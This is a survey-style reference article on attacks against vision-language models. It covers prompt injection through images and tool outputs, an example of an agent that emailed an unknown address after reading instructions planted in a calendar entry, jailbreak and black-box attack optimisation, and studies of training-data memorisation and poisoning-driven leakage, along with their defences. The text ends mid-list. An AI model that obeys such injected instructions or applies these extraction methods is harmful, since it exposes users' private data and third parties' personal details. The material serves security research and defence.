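# Exploitation attacks on vision-language models: leaked training data, misused tools and hijacked agents

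## What exploitation means and how it differs from jailbreaking

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and, in most cases discussed here, answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned invoices and, increasingly, operate software from screenshots. An exploitation attack uses one of the model's normal abilities to harm someone. For example, the model may reveal a phone number from its training data, send an email its user never asked for, or generate text for so long that the operator's costs rise. Jailbreaking, the better-known attack, instead gets a model to produce content that its safety training or filters should block.

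Exploitation and jailbreaking overlap, and writers disagree about what to call them and where to separate them. The distinction still matters for defence. Training a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions does little to stop it from forwarding a user's mailbox to a stranger, because forwarding mail is part of a mail assistant's job.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models studied in attack research have three parts, which process the input in order: an encoder E, a projector P and a decoder D. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) write this as M = D ∘ P ∘ E in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on these models. In the larger models, the decoder is a complete language model like those behind text chatbots.

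The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture. ViT-L/14, the encoder in the open model LLaVA, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The language model is built to process a different kind of vector, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so the projector converts the encoder's output into vectors that the model can process alongside those of the tokens. In LLaVA, the projector is a single linear layer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, call the projector the adapter and list the three parts for thirteen open models.

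The language model then processes the whole input, predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it produces a special end token. LLaVA and related models put the image vectors in the same sequence as the user's words. Flamingo and OpenFlamingo bring the image in through extra attention layers instead, but the image still affects next-token prediction.

Words inside a picture also take this route. The encoder preserves enough of the letter shapes for the language model to read them, which is what users want when they photograph a menu or a receipt. But the model then cannot reliably tell who wrote which words. The software developer Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications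 to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Willison recorded a simple early example of the effect with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. A user asked for a description of a plain white picture containing a line of text that said to stop describing the image and say hello, and GPT-4V replied with a greeting. A defence might transcribe an image first and screen the transcript. However, NVIDIA researchers point out that newer models process visual tokens directly in their core layers, without a separate image-to-text step, so there is no transcript to screen unless the developer adds one.

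### From answers to actions

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where it observes, chooses an action for the software to carry out, and observes again. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the common pattern. A system message lists the available tools, and the user sets a task. At each step the model writes some reasoning, names a tool and its arguments, and reads what the tool returns, until it finishes the task or a limit stops the run.

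A tool call is model output that names a tool, written as structured text and often in the JSON data format. It might contain the name of an email function followed by a recipient, a subject and a body. The surrounding program, not the model, then reads the call and sends the email, in some applications with no person checking.

Before each step, the program joins the system message, the user's request and the tool results into one sequence, with special markers to label the role of each part. Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers tell the parts apart, because the model processes all of them with the same attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. In one of their runs, a user asked an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, who else was coming to a networking event. The agent looked in the calendar, where the researchers had planted instructions in an entry,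 and emailed an address the user had never mentioned.

The planted material in that run was text. A computer-use agent works from screenshots and acts by clicking and typing, so it would receive the same calendar entry as pixels, along with every advertisement and pop-up on the screen.

Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker controls, including images, and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads and sends email has all three by design, and anyone who knows the email address can send it content.

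### A narrow sense of the word and a broad one

Dai and colleagues sort attacks by goal into jailbreak, camouflage and exploitation. In their scheme, a jailbreak gets around a defence to reach harmful or unauthorised content, namely violent or pornographic images, hateful memes, harmful text and private data.

A camouflage attack tricks the model into producing an incorrect output. This may be only a wrong caption, but the category also includes what the survey calls operational hijacking. In one example, researchers poisoned the training data of a driving model so that it would advise accelerating towards a pedestrian holding a red balloon. In another, they used altered images to make a model misuse its tools.

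Dai and colleagues use "exploitation" only for attacks that increase the time or energy needed to run a model. They describe these as less common than other types of attack and discuss only one against vision-language models, called Verbose Images.

They separate jailbreaking from camouflage on the ground that a jailbroken answer meets the request and only a defence would have blocked it, while a camouflage output fails the logic of the task. This distinction works for a poison recipe and a miscaptioned photograph, but it fits tool misuse badly. A call that forwards someone's mail is well formed and sensible as a response to the planted instructions, but it serves the attacker.

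The survey's treatment of private data is also awkward. One of its examples is the extraction of private information from GPT-2, a 2019 text model that was not trained to refuse requests, so the attackers had no defence to get around.

This reference uses "exploitation" more broadly, for any attack that turns a model's memory, perception, tool use or computation against someone, whether or not it bypasses a safety rule. The broad sense is used here for convenience, and neither it nor the narrow sense is settled usage. Liu and colleagues divide attacks into adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, and use "exploitation" loosely for things like bias manipulation and privacy breaches. Readers may therefore need to check which sense another paper uses.

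### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The related distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking has had more influence on security practice. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection" on the model of SQL injection, published "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" in March 2024 because he kept seeing people use one term for the other. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording. He defines prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications built on language models that work by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. If trusted and untrusted text are not joined, he does not count the attack as prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as attempts to defeat the safety filters inside the model itself.

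He insists on the distinction because, as he wrote in 2025, developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection. They do not see it as their problem if a model embarrasses its vendor by producing a recipe for napalm. But prompt injection exposes the users of those developers' own applications.

Not everyone accepts the separation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. NIST classifies prompting attacks by the attacker's position. Direct attacks, which include jailbreaking, come from the system's main user, while indirect prompt injection comes from someone who controls a document or web page that the model will read. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits a discussion on X, whose participants included Willison,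 with changing its author's mind on the subject. Hofer and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by what the attacker wants, which is prohibited content in a jailbreak and control over someone else's agent in the prompt injections they study.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Willison defines prompt injection by its structure and jailbreaking by its target, so one attack can be both. For example, text hidden in a web page may lead a model to produce content that its filters should have stopped.

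Other attacks are neither jailbreaking nor prompt injection, so those two terms aren't enough to classify them. Suppose a user coaxes a stranger's address out of a model that has no rule against giving it. The user hasn't subverted a filter, and the attack would work just as well if there were no developer's prompt to override.

### Four questions put to one assistant

Willison's distinction already depends on who supplies the hostile input and on what it defeats. Two further questions, about the victim and about the output, make it into a test that covers the rest:

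1. Who attacks: the person using the model, or someone who supplies material that the model will read?
2. Who suffers the harm?
3. Which boundary fails?
4. Would the same output be acceptable in another setting?

Whether an output would be harmful in other settings bears most directly on defence. Safety training teaches a model to withhold certain content, which suits outputs that are harmful almost anywhere. A content check won't detect a problem when the output is ordinary, so defenders have to consider who asked, where the information came from or how much computation the answer used.

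Consider an assistant that runs on a vision-language model, reads its user's email, opens attached pictures and sends replies.

(a) The user asks the model how to poison someone without detection, and wraps the request in a role play to get past a refusal. The user is the attacker, and the harm would fall on whoever the instructions are later used against. The attack breaks the developer's rule about content. The developer wants the model to withhold the answer from nearly everyone, so few settings would make it acceptable. This is jailbreaking, and it does not involve the mailbox.

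(b) An outsider emails the user a picture, and the user asks for a summary of new messages. Something in the picture makes the assistant forward private mail to the outsider. It could be legible words, or the picture could be an optimised image, whose pixels a computation has adjusted to produce a chosen output. The victims are the user and everyone whose messages are forwarded. The attack breaks the boundary between the user's instructions and material the assistant was only supposed to read. The output is a request to forward an email, which the assistant should produce when its user asks for it. In Willison's terms, this is prompt injection. In 2024 he defined it using joined "strings", which fits an image without words poorly, but in 2025 he wrote of untrusted text "(or images)".

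(c) The user questions the assistant about a stranger and obtains a phone number that appeared in one of the model's training documents. The attacker is again the user, but the person harmed is not in the conversation and may never have used the product. The attack crosses the boundary that keeps training data confidential. The same number would be acceptable in a directory that its owner had agreed to join, or in a reply to the owner.

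Unlike the other attacks, this one also requires proof of where the answer came from. A model that gives a correct phone number may have found it in the open mailbox or through a web search, or may have guessed it. The number is a leak from training only if the model memorised it, meaning that it can answer because a particular example was in its training data. Researchers therefore need specially designed tests to detect memorisation, such as removing the answer from a document the model was trained on and then asking the model for it.

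(d) A picture makes the assistant write a description many times longer than anyone needs. Either the user or an outsider could supply the picture. Whoever pays for the computation bears the cost. Dai and colleagues list wasted quotas and long waits for users, and a risk of server failure for providers if many attackers act at once. The attack exceeds a budget that many applications never state. The text may contain nothing false or forbidden, and another user might have asked for a description of that length.

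Applied to these attacks, the two published taxonomies that come closest give different answers:

| Attack on the assistant | Dai and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| User obtains forbidden instructions | Jailbreak | Misuse enablement |
| Picture makes it forward mail | Camouflage | Integrity violation and privacy compromise |
| User recovers a stranger's details | Jailbreak | Privacy compromise |
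| Picture makes it run far too long | Exploitation | Availability breakdown |

NIST classifies attacks by the property the attacker damages, so its categories closely, though not perfectly, follow the question about boundaries. It describes an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's timely access to a system, but a picture that only raises the operator's bill may not slow anyone down. NIST's scheme still separates the example of the stranger's phone number from that of the poison recipe, which is the distinction a study of exploitation needs most.

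### Where the categories overlap

An attack may need a jailbreak as one of its steps. Jailbreaks often concern privacy. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, includes leaking personally identifiable information among the behaviours that jailbreaks elicit from models trained to avoid them. If a developer has trained an assistant to decline questions about private individuals, a user who wants a stranger's phone number must first get past the refusal, which is jailbreaking, and then recover the number, which is training data extraction.

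Jailbreaking and extraction can each succeed without the other. A user may talk the model out of its refusal but receive an invented number, so the jailbreak succeeds and the extraction fails. If a model never refuses, extraction may succeed without a jailbreak. A study that counts only refusals therefore cannot show how much a model has memorised.

The same holds for private facts that a model infers from a photograph. Dai and colleagues report an attack that got GPT-4V to identify people and draw sensitive inferences about them. The attackers left the images unchanged and relied on wording, such as placing the question in a hypothetical scenario. Dai and colleagues class the attack as a jailbreak, which describes its method. The attack used the model's ordinary perception to harm the person in the photograph.

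Prompt injection can also deliver a jailbreak. NIST describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the developer's instructions and obtain restricted output. A poisoned picture in the mailbox may need something similar if the developer has trained the model to distrust instructions in attachments. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a prompt hidden in an image that leads either to unauthorised actions or to the disclosure of sensitive information. Because one technique can serve several goals, NIST lists some classes of attack more than once. The four questions describe such mixed attacks better than a single label does, because they can be answered separately for each step.

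### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

Studies of these attacks differ in the access they assume, and their results mean little without it. White-box access means access to the model's weights, and black-box access means working without them. The difference is clearest for an optimised image. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker takes an ordinary image x, a text t and a desired output y, and looks for a change δ to the pixels that will

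minimise L(M(x + δ, t), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is a loss, which falls as the desired output becomes more likely, and ε limits how far the altered image may differ from the original. The efficient way to solve this is to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels step by step to reduce the loss. The gradient is computed backwards through the model, which requires access to its weights.

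An attacker without the weights can send many inputs and learn from the outputs, or can optimise the image on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. An attacker with grey-box access knows some parts of the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has gradients only from the pre-trained image encoder.

Black-box attacks can be stronger than white-box ones. Hofer and colleagues compared a white-box, gradient-based method with a black-box method in which one language model writes attack texts, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the higher-scoring texts. Against Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded in 24.1% of attempts and the black-box method in 45.2%. They attribute the difference to instability in the gradient search under reasonable computing budgets.

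The ranking may not hold for images, because these attacks were text. Text changes only in whole tokens, while pixels can change by small amounts, which suits gradient methods much better. Attack texts optimised on the small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5, a commercial model, although the black-box method succeeded about 5% of the time when it could query GPT-5 directly.

An attack's success can be measured by its attempt rate, the share of runs in which the agent tries to do what the attacker wants, and its completion rate, the share in which it finishes. If a picture leads the mail assistant to start forwarding messages in 40 of 100 runs, and the messages reach the outsider in 10, the attempt rate is 40% and the completion rate is 10%. The gap may exist because a defence stopped the attack or because the agent made a mistake, such as filling in the wrong address. Only a defence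 is reassuring, because a more capable model will make fewer mistakes.

Hofer and colleagues worked in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat accounts. A program measures completion by checking the accounts after each run, for instance to see whether the email was sent. To guide their black-box search, they used a looser measure that is closer to counting attempts. It scored, from 1 to 10, how far the agent's first response showed an intent to follow the planted goal. AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks as if a user had openly requested them. An agent that cannot complete a task on request will not complete it under attack either, so its low completion rate reflects a lack of ability rather than safety.

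Hofer and colleagues also report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if any of four independent attempts works. For GPT-5, this figure is much higher than the success rate per attempt. The second measure fits better when the attacker can try again, as someone who can send a hundred emails usually can.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. It doesn't require access to the model's weights. For example, an attacker who knows that a mail filter looks for certain phrasings, and rewords a message until it gets through, is adaptive but still black-box. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the agent's tools and prompt templates, even where the weights are hidden. They follow the principle in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

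A defence tested only against a fixed list of old attacks may do well because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. For a related reason, Willison is deeply suspicious of commercial products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He writes that in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade", and an attacker who knows the product can concentrate on the remaining 5%.

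## Training experiments that measure memorised secrets

Researchers can most reliably tell whether a model memorised a person's phone number, rather than finding or guessing it, by training the model twice, once with the document that contains the number and once without. They then ask both versions the same question. If only the version trained on the document answers correctly, the document is very probably the cause.

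Outsiders cannot make this comparison with a commercial model because they do not control its training. Even those who do control it need at least one extra training run. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fairly small models that researchers fine-tuned themselves, meaning they trained a finished model further on a new dataset.

### Blanking out the answer

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) applied the comparison to models that answer questions about scanned documents. They say nobody had previously tested whether such models reveal private training samples. They used DocVQA, a public dataset with about 40,000 training samples drawn from letters, advertisements, reports, tickets and other industrial documents. Each sample has a page image I, a question Q and an answer a. The answer always appears on the page, so the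 task only requires reading.

This allows a simple test, which is to cover the answer and ask again. Pinto and colleagues call a sample extractable if the model f still answers correctly:

f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a,

where I⁻ᵃ is the page with every occurrence of the answer removed. Suppose a training page shows a travel ticket and the question asks for its serial number. The researchers put a white box over the number. A model that still gives it cannot have read it from the page. The test also resembles a plausible attack, in which someone has a copy of a form with one field missing and asks the model to fill it in.

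Pinto and colleagues used text-recognition software to locate the answers they wanted to cover, but it sometimes missed one, which the model could then read. They therefore checked by hand about 5,400 randomly chosen answers from some 1,200 pages. They discarded answers that were still visible and those a reader could work out from the rest of the page, such as a total below a list of amounts. The remaining 4,654 samples served as canaries, which are training examples chosen to measure leakage.

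The team fine-tuned three models on DocVQA: Donut (176 million parameters), Pix2Struct (versions with 282 million and 1.3 billion) and PaLI-3 (5 billion). All date from 2022 or 2023 and are small by current standards. The team decided when to stop each training run based on performance on held-out data, a standard precaution against overfitting, so the leaks do not simply reflect careless training.

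Even a model that has never seen a canary can answer some of the covered questions. DocVQA repeats certain page numbers and company names so often that they make good guesses. To separate such guesses from memory, Pinto and colleagues trained a second copy of each model without any of the canaries. If E is the set of answers extractable from the full model and G the set extractable from the second copy, the number of memorised answers is

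|M| = |E − G|.

This counts the answers in E that are not in G, rather than the difference between the two totals. If the full model gave 100 answers and the second copy gave 60, with 50 in common, the count would be 50.

The count was 63 (about 1.4% of the canaries) for Donut at its highest training resolution and about 94 for Pix2Struct. Some of the memorised answers were personal details that occur only once in the training set, mostly people's names, sensitive locations such as travel destinations, or serial numbers of tickets and products. PaLI-3 at its highest resolution output no personal details in this test.

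### Why low resolution raises memorisation

As Pinto and colleagues lowered the resolution of Donut's training images, the count rose from 63 to 109, then 168, and finally 756, or about 16% of the canaries. They attribute this to training, which rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. A model can learn to read sharp print, but when the print is too blurred to read, it can still improve its score by associating the question and the general look of the page with the answer.

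A more recent experiment supports this explanation without varying resolution. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer vision-language models to find buttons and fields in screenshots. They added canaries to the training examples that told the model to type a random reference code. They left the code visible in the screenshots in one version of the training set and masked it in the other, so that the model could only learn to connect the code with the rest of the screen. They then masked the code in every test.

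They measured memory by exposure. The model ranks the true code against 19,999 decoys by likelihood, and if the true code comes in at rank r, then

exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(r).

A code ranked first in the list has the maximum exposure, about 14.29, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, median exposure reached the maximum after the model had seen each masked canary four times. When the codes were visible, median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances, close to chance. The model trained on visible codes had learned to copy them from the screenshot, and when the researchers put a different code there, it typed the new one 91.2% of the time.

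A page too blurred to read is much like a page with its answer masked. The team also tested an intermediate condition, in which the screenshot showed the code's characters in binary notation. This kept all the information but made it harder to use, and exposure was between that of the other two conditions for up to 16 appearances. Donut's results at intermediate resolutions fit this pattern, although pages of real text differ from screenshots with random codes.

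Results from Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest that any such count, including Donut's 63, depends on the training recipe and the set of canaries. Canaries that appeared only twice had a median exposure of 9.97, which rose to the maximum when the researchers added other canaries that appeared more often. Under a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, the model memorised canaries more strongly when they appeared later in training, but the effect reversed when the rate shrank during training.

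PaLI-3 leaked less even though its training images had about 1.1 million pixels, against about 5 million for Donut's sharpest. Pinto and colleagues credit its earlier training on images and text from across the web. A model that reads well has less to gain from memorising, and on unseen DocVQA pages PaLI-3 scored 87.6 on a measure of how closely answers match the correct text, against 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct and 67.5 for the best Donut. PaLI-3 could also answer some covered questions from general knowledge, for example by expanding an acronym. Its second copy could do the same, so the study did not count those answers. The earlier training is a plausible explanation, but the models also differ in size and architecture, and the study did not vary that training separately.

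### A score from fifty training runs

Training is partly random, so comparing a single pair of models can give a false result. If any model would give the right answer half the time, whether or not it trained on the sample, then in one comparison out of four the full model will be right and the second copy wrong by chance, and the answer will count as memorised.

Pinto and colleagues therefore checked their method with a score that averages over many runs. They adapted it from a definition of memorisation that Feldman proposed in 2019. The extractable memorisation score of a sample is

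P(correct from the covered page, after training on the sample) − P(correct from the covered page, after training without it).

To estimate it, they trained on 50 versions of the dataset, arranged so that each canary was present in exactly 25 and absent from the other 25. They also computed a simplicity score, which adds the two probabilities. Low memorisation can mean that every model knows the answer or that none does, and simplicity tells these cases apart. Three invented canaries illustrate the arithmetic:

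| Covered answer | Correct, of 25 trained on it | Correct, of 25 trained without it | Memorisation | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket serial number | 20 | 1 | 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Page number | 24 | 23 | 0.96 − 0.92 = 0.04 | 1.88 |
| Handwritten initials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The serial number is a leak, because a model can almost never supply it without having seen the page. The page number is easy to guess, and the initials cannot be extracted at all. With 25 models on each side, the score can only change in steps of 0.04, so small differences between canaries mean little.

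The great majority of the real canaries, tested on Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct, scored zero on both measures. Answers that the second copy could also give had low memorisation scores, as expected. Answers that the simple comparison had counted as memorised had memorisation scores from 0 to 1. For most of these, memorisation and simplicity were nearly equal, which happens only when models that never saw the sample almost never answer correctly. The simple comparison, which needs only two models, therefore finds mostly real memorisation, with some false positives.

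Most researchers lack the computing power for the fuller method. Training Donut, a model with 176 million parameters, once at its highest resolution took 64 high-end graphics processors a full day, so 50 such runs would take 3,200 processor-days.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has the exact training question and a perfect copy of the page except for the answer. Few real attackers would have both, so Pinto and colleagues relaxed both assumptions.

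Removing all text from the page and leaving only the layout and pictures reduced Donut's count from 63 to 26 and Pix2Struct's from about 94 to 27. Most of the personal details that remained occur more than six times in the training data. This case corresponds to an attacker who knows what a standard form looks like but has no filled-in copy.

Rewording the question also considerably reduced the number of memorised answers, though both models still revealed several personal details that occur only once. Fewer answers were lost when the researchers brightened, darkened, rotated or shifted the page, so an attacker would not need a perfect scan. Changing the brightness had the least effect.

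The researchers then paired each question with an unrelated page. Donut still gave 4 of the original answers and Pix2Struct 21, including area codes, names and dates that occur once or twice in the training data. With the right page and an unrelated question, neither model gave any of the original answers. Recall of these answers seems to depend more on the question than on the image. This helps an attacker somewhat, because a question about a ticket number is easier to guess than the contents of a particular ticket.

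### Training a model to abstain

Pinto and colleagues also tested defences. The most successful, which they call extraction blocking, adds a second copy of each training sample in which the answer is covered and the correct response is a fixed statement that the answer is not present. The model thus learns to abstain when it cannot see the answer. The other defences interfere with the question, either by rewording it or by attaching a short random string. For Donut, the results were:

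| Defence | Memorised answers left | Change in DocVQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 38 | −3.4 |
| Random string before the question | 34 | −3.1 |
| Random string after the question | 26 | −12.5 |
| Train to abstain | 2 | +1.2 |

Abstention training left no memorised answers in PaLI-3 or either version of Pix2Struct. It also raised their scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points, which is unusual for a privacy measure. The extra examples probably help by teaching the models to rely on the page.

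Pinto and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the method reduces extractable personal information to zero. When they attacked the protected models with the altered pages and questions described above, most counts stayed at or close to zero, but Donut gave six memorised answers when they brightened the page, one of them a personal detail. These variations were not designed to defeat abstention, so they are not an adaptive attack. The researchers call the defence a heuristic that a more sophisticated attack might get past.

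A model that abstains in a characteristic way on pages it was trained on may help an attacker with membership inference, which means deciding whether a given example was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive when the training data is a collection of medical records.

The defence suits tasks where software can find the answer on the page and cover it, and it would be harder to apply where the answer takes several steps of reasoning. The experiment also did not test whether the model still stores the secrets. If it does, abstention works much like a refusal, and an attacker might find a way around it. Pinto and colleagues suggest differential privacy as an alternative with formal guarantees. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model, but they warn that it is difficult to apply to vision-language models without a serious loss of accuracy.

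### Objects that a caption leaves out

The covered-answer test does not work on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model from OpenAI, because CLIP does not answer questions. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. Developers use such models for image search and classification, and as the image encoder in larger systems such as LLaVA. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that it is hard to find out what CLIP has memorised because it has no decoder to turn vectors back into words or pictures.

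Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, found an indirect way. A caption rarely mentions everything in a photograph. If a model associates a caption with objects that it does not mention, and a similar model that never saw the photograph does so less, then the first model has retained something of that particular picture. Their test works as follows:

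1. Train model A on one random set of captioned images and model B on another, with no images in common.
2. Take a caption from A's training set. For each model, find the images closest to the caption in a public collection that neither model trained on.
3. List the objects in the retrieved images with an object detector, and compare them with the objects in the original photograph.
4. Measure how much better A's list matches than B's.

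For example, a photograph captioned "lunch by the lake" might also show a dog and a canoe. Both models will retrieve images of lakes and picnic tables. If A's images also include dogs and canoes but B's don't, that suggests memorisation. Comparing A with B rules out what any model would learn about lakes in general.

Jayaraman and colleagues summarise the result for a whole training set with a precision gap. Precision is the share of objects in the retrieved images that also appear in the original. The gap is the fraction of training examples on which A has higher precision, minus the fraction on which B does. Without memorisation, the models would be interchangeable, so the gap would be zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.1%. The gap is a net figure and ignores the size of each difference, so 9.1% is not the share of training images that the model memorised.

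Memorisation was also uneven. For the ten training examples most at risk, A's precision and recall (the share of the original's objects that the test recovers) could exceed B's by more than 0.3. Increasing the training set from 1 million pairs towards 50 million reduced average memorisation, but some examples remained strongly memorised. A few people's photographs can therefore leak much more than the rest even when the average is low.

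Of the four defences tested, hiding random parts of the captions during training worked best. Hiding 30% of the caption tokens cut the precision gap from 9.1% to 3.4%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, from 25.2% to 24.1%. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which introduces a different measure of memorisation in CLIP, reports no such trade-off between memorisation and performance. It also criticises the déjà vu test for considering only objects and not, for instance, their spatial arrangement.

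The test requires two specially trained models and their training data, so it cannot assess a downloaded model. In a follow-up, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replace the second model with simpler estimates of what a caption would normally suggest. They find that open-source models typically memorise less on average than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

The harm is also milder than in the document experiments. Someone who already has a caption may learn that the picture contained a canoe, but the test does not recover a name or a number. It does show that an image encoder can retain details of individual pictures. The experiment does not test whether a larger model built on that encoder would reveal those details in its answers.

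### Facts learned from pictures and recalled through text

A personal assistant might learn a fact from a photograph and later be asked about it in writing. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can recall facts in one form after learning them in the other. They invented 100 people, each with a name, a set of synthetic portraits and a set of written descriptions of their appearance. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name each person from either portraits alone or descriptions alone, then tested it on new portraits and new descriptions.

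Using invented people partly replaces the need for a second model as a comparison, because Gemma could not have learned who they are from earlier training. It could still guess, however, because the researchers chose names to suit each person's gender and demographic background. There were 16 combinations of the two, and a model that had learned only this pattern would be right about one time in six if the groups were equal in size.

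The transfer was well above that level but far from complete, and it was stronger from portraits to descriptions than the reverse. In runs that also taught the model each person's favourite number, models trained on portraits named nearly everyone from new portraits and 62% to 68% from descriptions. Models trained on descriptions named nearly everyone from descriptions but only 35% or 36% from portraits. Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better in both forms, but the relation between the two stayed about the same.

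An auditor who asks a model only written questions can miss a fact that a photograph would bring out. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to make models forget names by training them on wrong ones. When a model had learned a name from portraits and they overwrote it using written descriptions, recall from descriptions dropped but recall from portraits changed little. A developer who tested only with text would wrongly conclude that the deletion had worked.

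Wen and colleagues also printed a random "favourite number" on the training portraits while still training the model only to give the person's name. When asked for the number, the model almost never gave it, but it did retain a trace. After 100 passes through the data, a membership inference test distinguished a person's own number from someone else's with a score of about 70%, where 50% is chance.

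Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, obtained a similar result with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. They stamped random usernames and ID numbers on training images for ordinary question answering. Direct questions revealed none of them, but a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell usernames in the training images from new ones. It was more accurate on these models than on models trained on unstamped images.

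Schwarzschild and colleagues' results with visible codes are consistent with this, since the model barely retained the codes even though they appeared in its input many times. Together, the experiments suggest that secrets are most at risk when a model is trained to produce them and cannot read them from the input. Models retain much less of the text that merely appears in training images, and an ordinary user could not recover a phone number from it by asking.

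### Leakage after tampering with training

All these measurements assume that nobody interferes with training. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone does. They fine-tuned two sizes of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on a dataset that included 100 medical forms with social security, credit card or phone numbers. Tampering raised the share of these secrets that could be extracted from 1–7% to 91–100%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 90% for vision-language models. The models' general performance did not noticeably decline, so a routine quality check would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

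Al Mamun and colleagues base these rates on the probability that a model assigns to the secret, not on whether the secret is its most likely answer, so the figures are not directly comparable with Pinto and colleagues' counts. The attacker in this experiment can change the loss function that training minimises and add their own samples to the data. They know the layout of the forms but not the secrets, and after training they can only query the model. In practice, this much access means an insider or a compromised training pipeline.

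A weaker version needs only a similar model to prepare it on and the ability to contribute training data. The paper gives its success rate as up to 83% in the introduction and 98% in the results section. Differentially private training stopped the models from stating the secrets, but the researchers recovered them with another attack, which works only if a service reveals how well the model predicts texts the attacker chooses.

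An attacker's control over the loss function is most plausible in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model, each on its own computers and with its own data. In a simulation with ten participants, one malicious participant extracted 86% to 100% of the targeted secrets in forms that the others held.

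## Tests for training data in finished models

A photographer who suspects that a company trained a model on her pictures cannot retrain the model without them and compare the two versions' answers. Most commercial developers also don't publish a list of their training data, so she cannot check whether she is right.

Membership inference uses other examples in place of the missing second model. Training pushes a model towards the answers in its training data, so it may respond to an image it has seen with more confidence, consistency or detail. The tester turns the response to an example x into a score s(x), and calls x a member of the training data if s(x) > λ. To choose the threshold λ, the tester usually needs scores for examples whose membership is already known, such as photographs taken after the model's release. The comparison is fair only if those examples resemble x in every respect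 except membership.

Studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The tester must already have the image, so a positive result shows only that the image was in the training data. This can still be sensitive, as with medical records, and a copyright owner may want to find it out.

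### Averaging over many samples

Early tests used the probabilities a model assigns to each token. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced several such tests and a benchmark, VL-MIA, that most later studies use. Commercial services often hide these probabilities or return them only for the few most likely tokens, so researchers have looked for tests that need only the text of the model's answer.

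In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from curated questions and answers about images. They trained LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another open model, on random portions of such data and kept the rest as non-members. They then asked LLaVA the original questions and measured how closely its answers matched the training answers. The AUC for single samples was only 0.567.

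They strengthened this signal in two ways. One was to test whole sets of samples, on the assumption that either all or none were in the training data. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a small difference becomes easier to see. The other was to vary the temperature T, a setting that many services let users change. If the model gives token j a raw score z_j, the probability of choosing that token is

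P(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

Raising the temperature makes the token probabilities more equal. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, this cuts the correct token's lead over the other tokens from 0.93 to 0.17 for a training example, but shrinks the gap between tokens only from 0.29 to 0.13 for an unseen example. Answers about training examples therefore lose more accuracy as the temperature rises.

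The researchers built four tests, each of which requires less from the tester than the one before:

- The shadow-model test requires similar data and enough computing power to train an imitation of the target. A classifier learns from the imitation how members and non-members respond to temperature.
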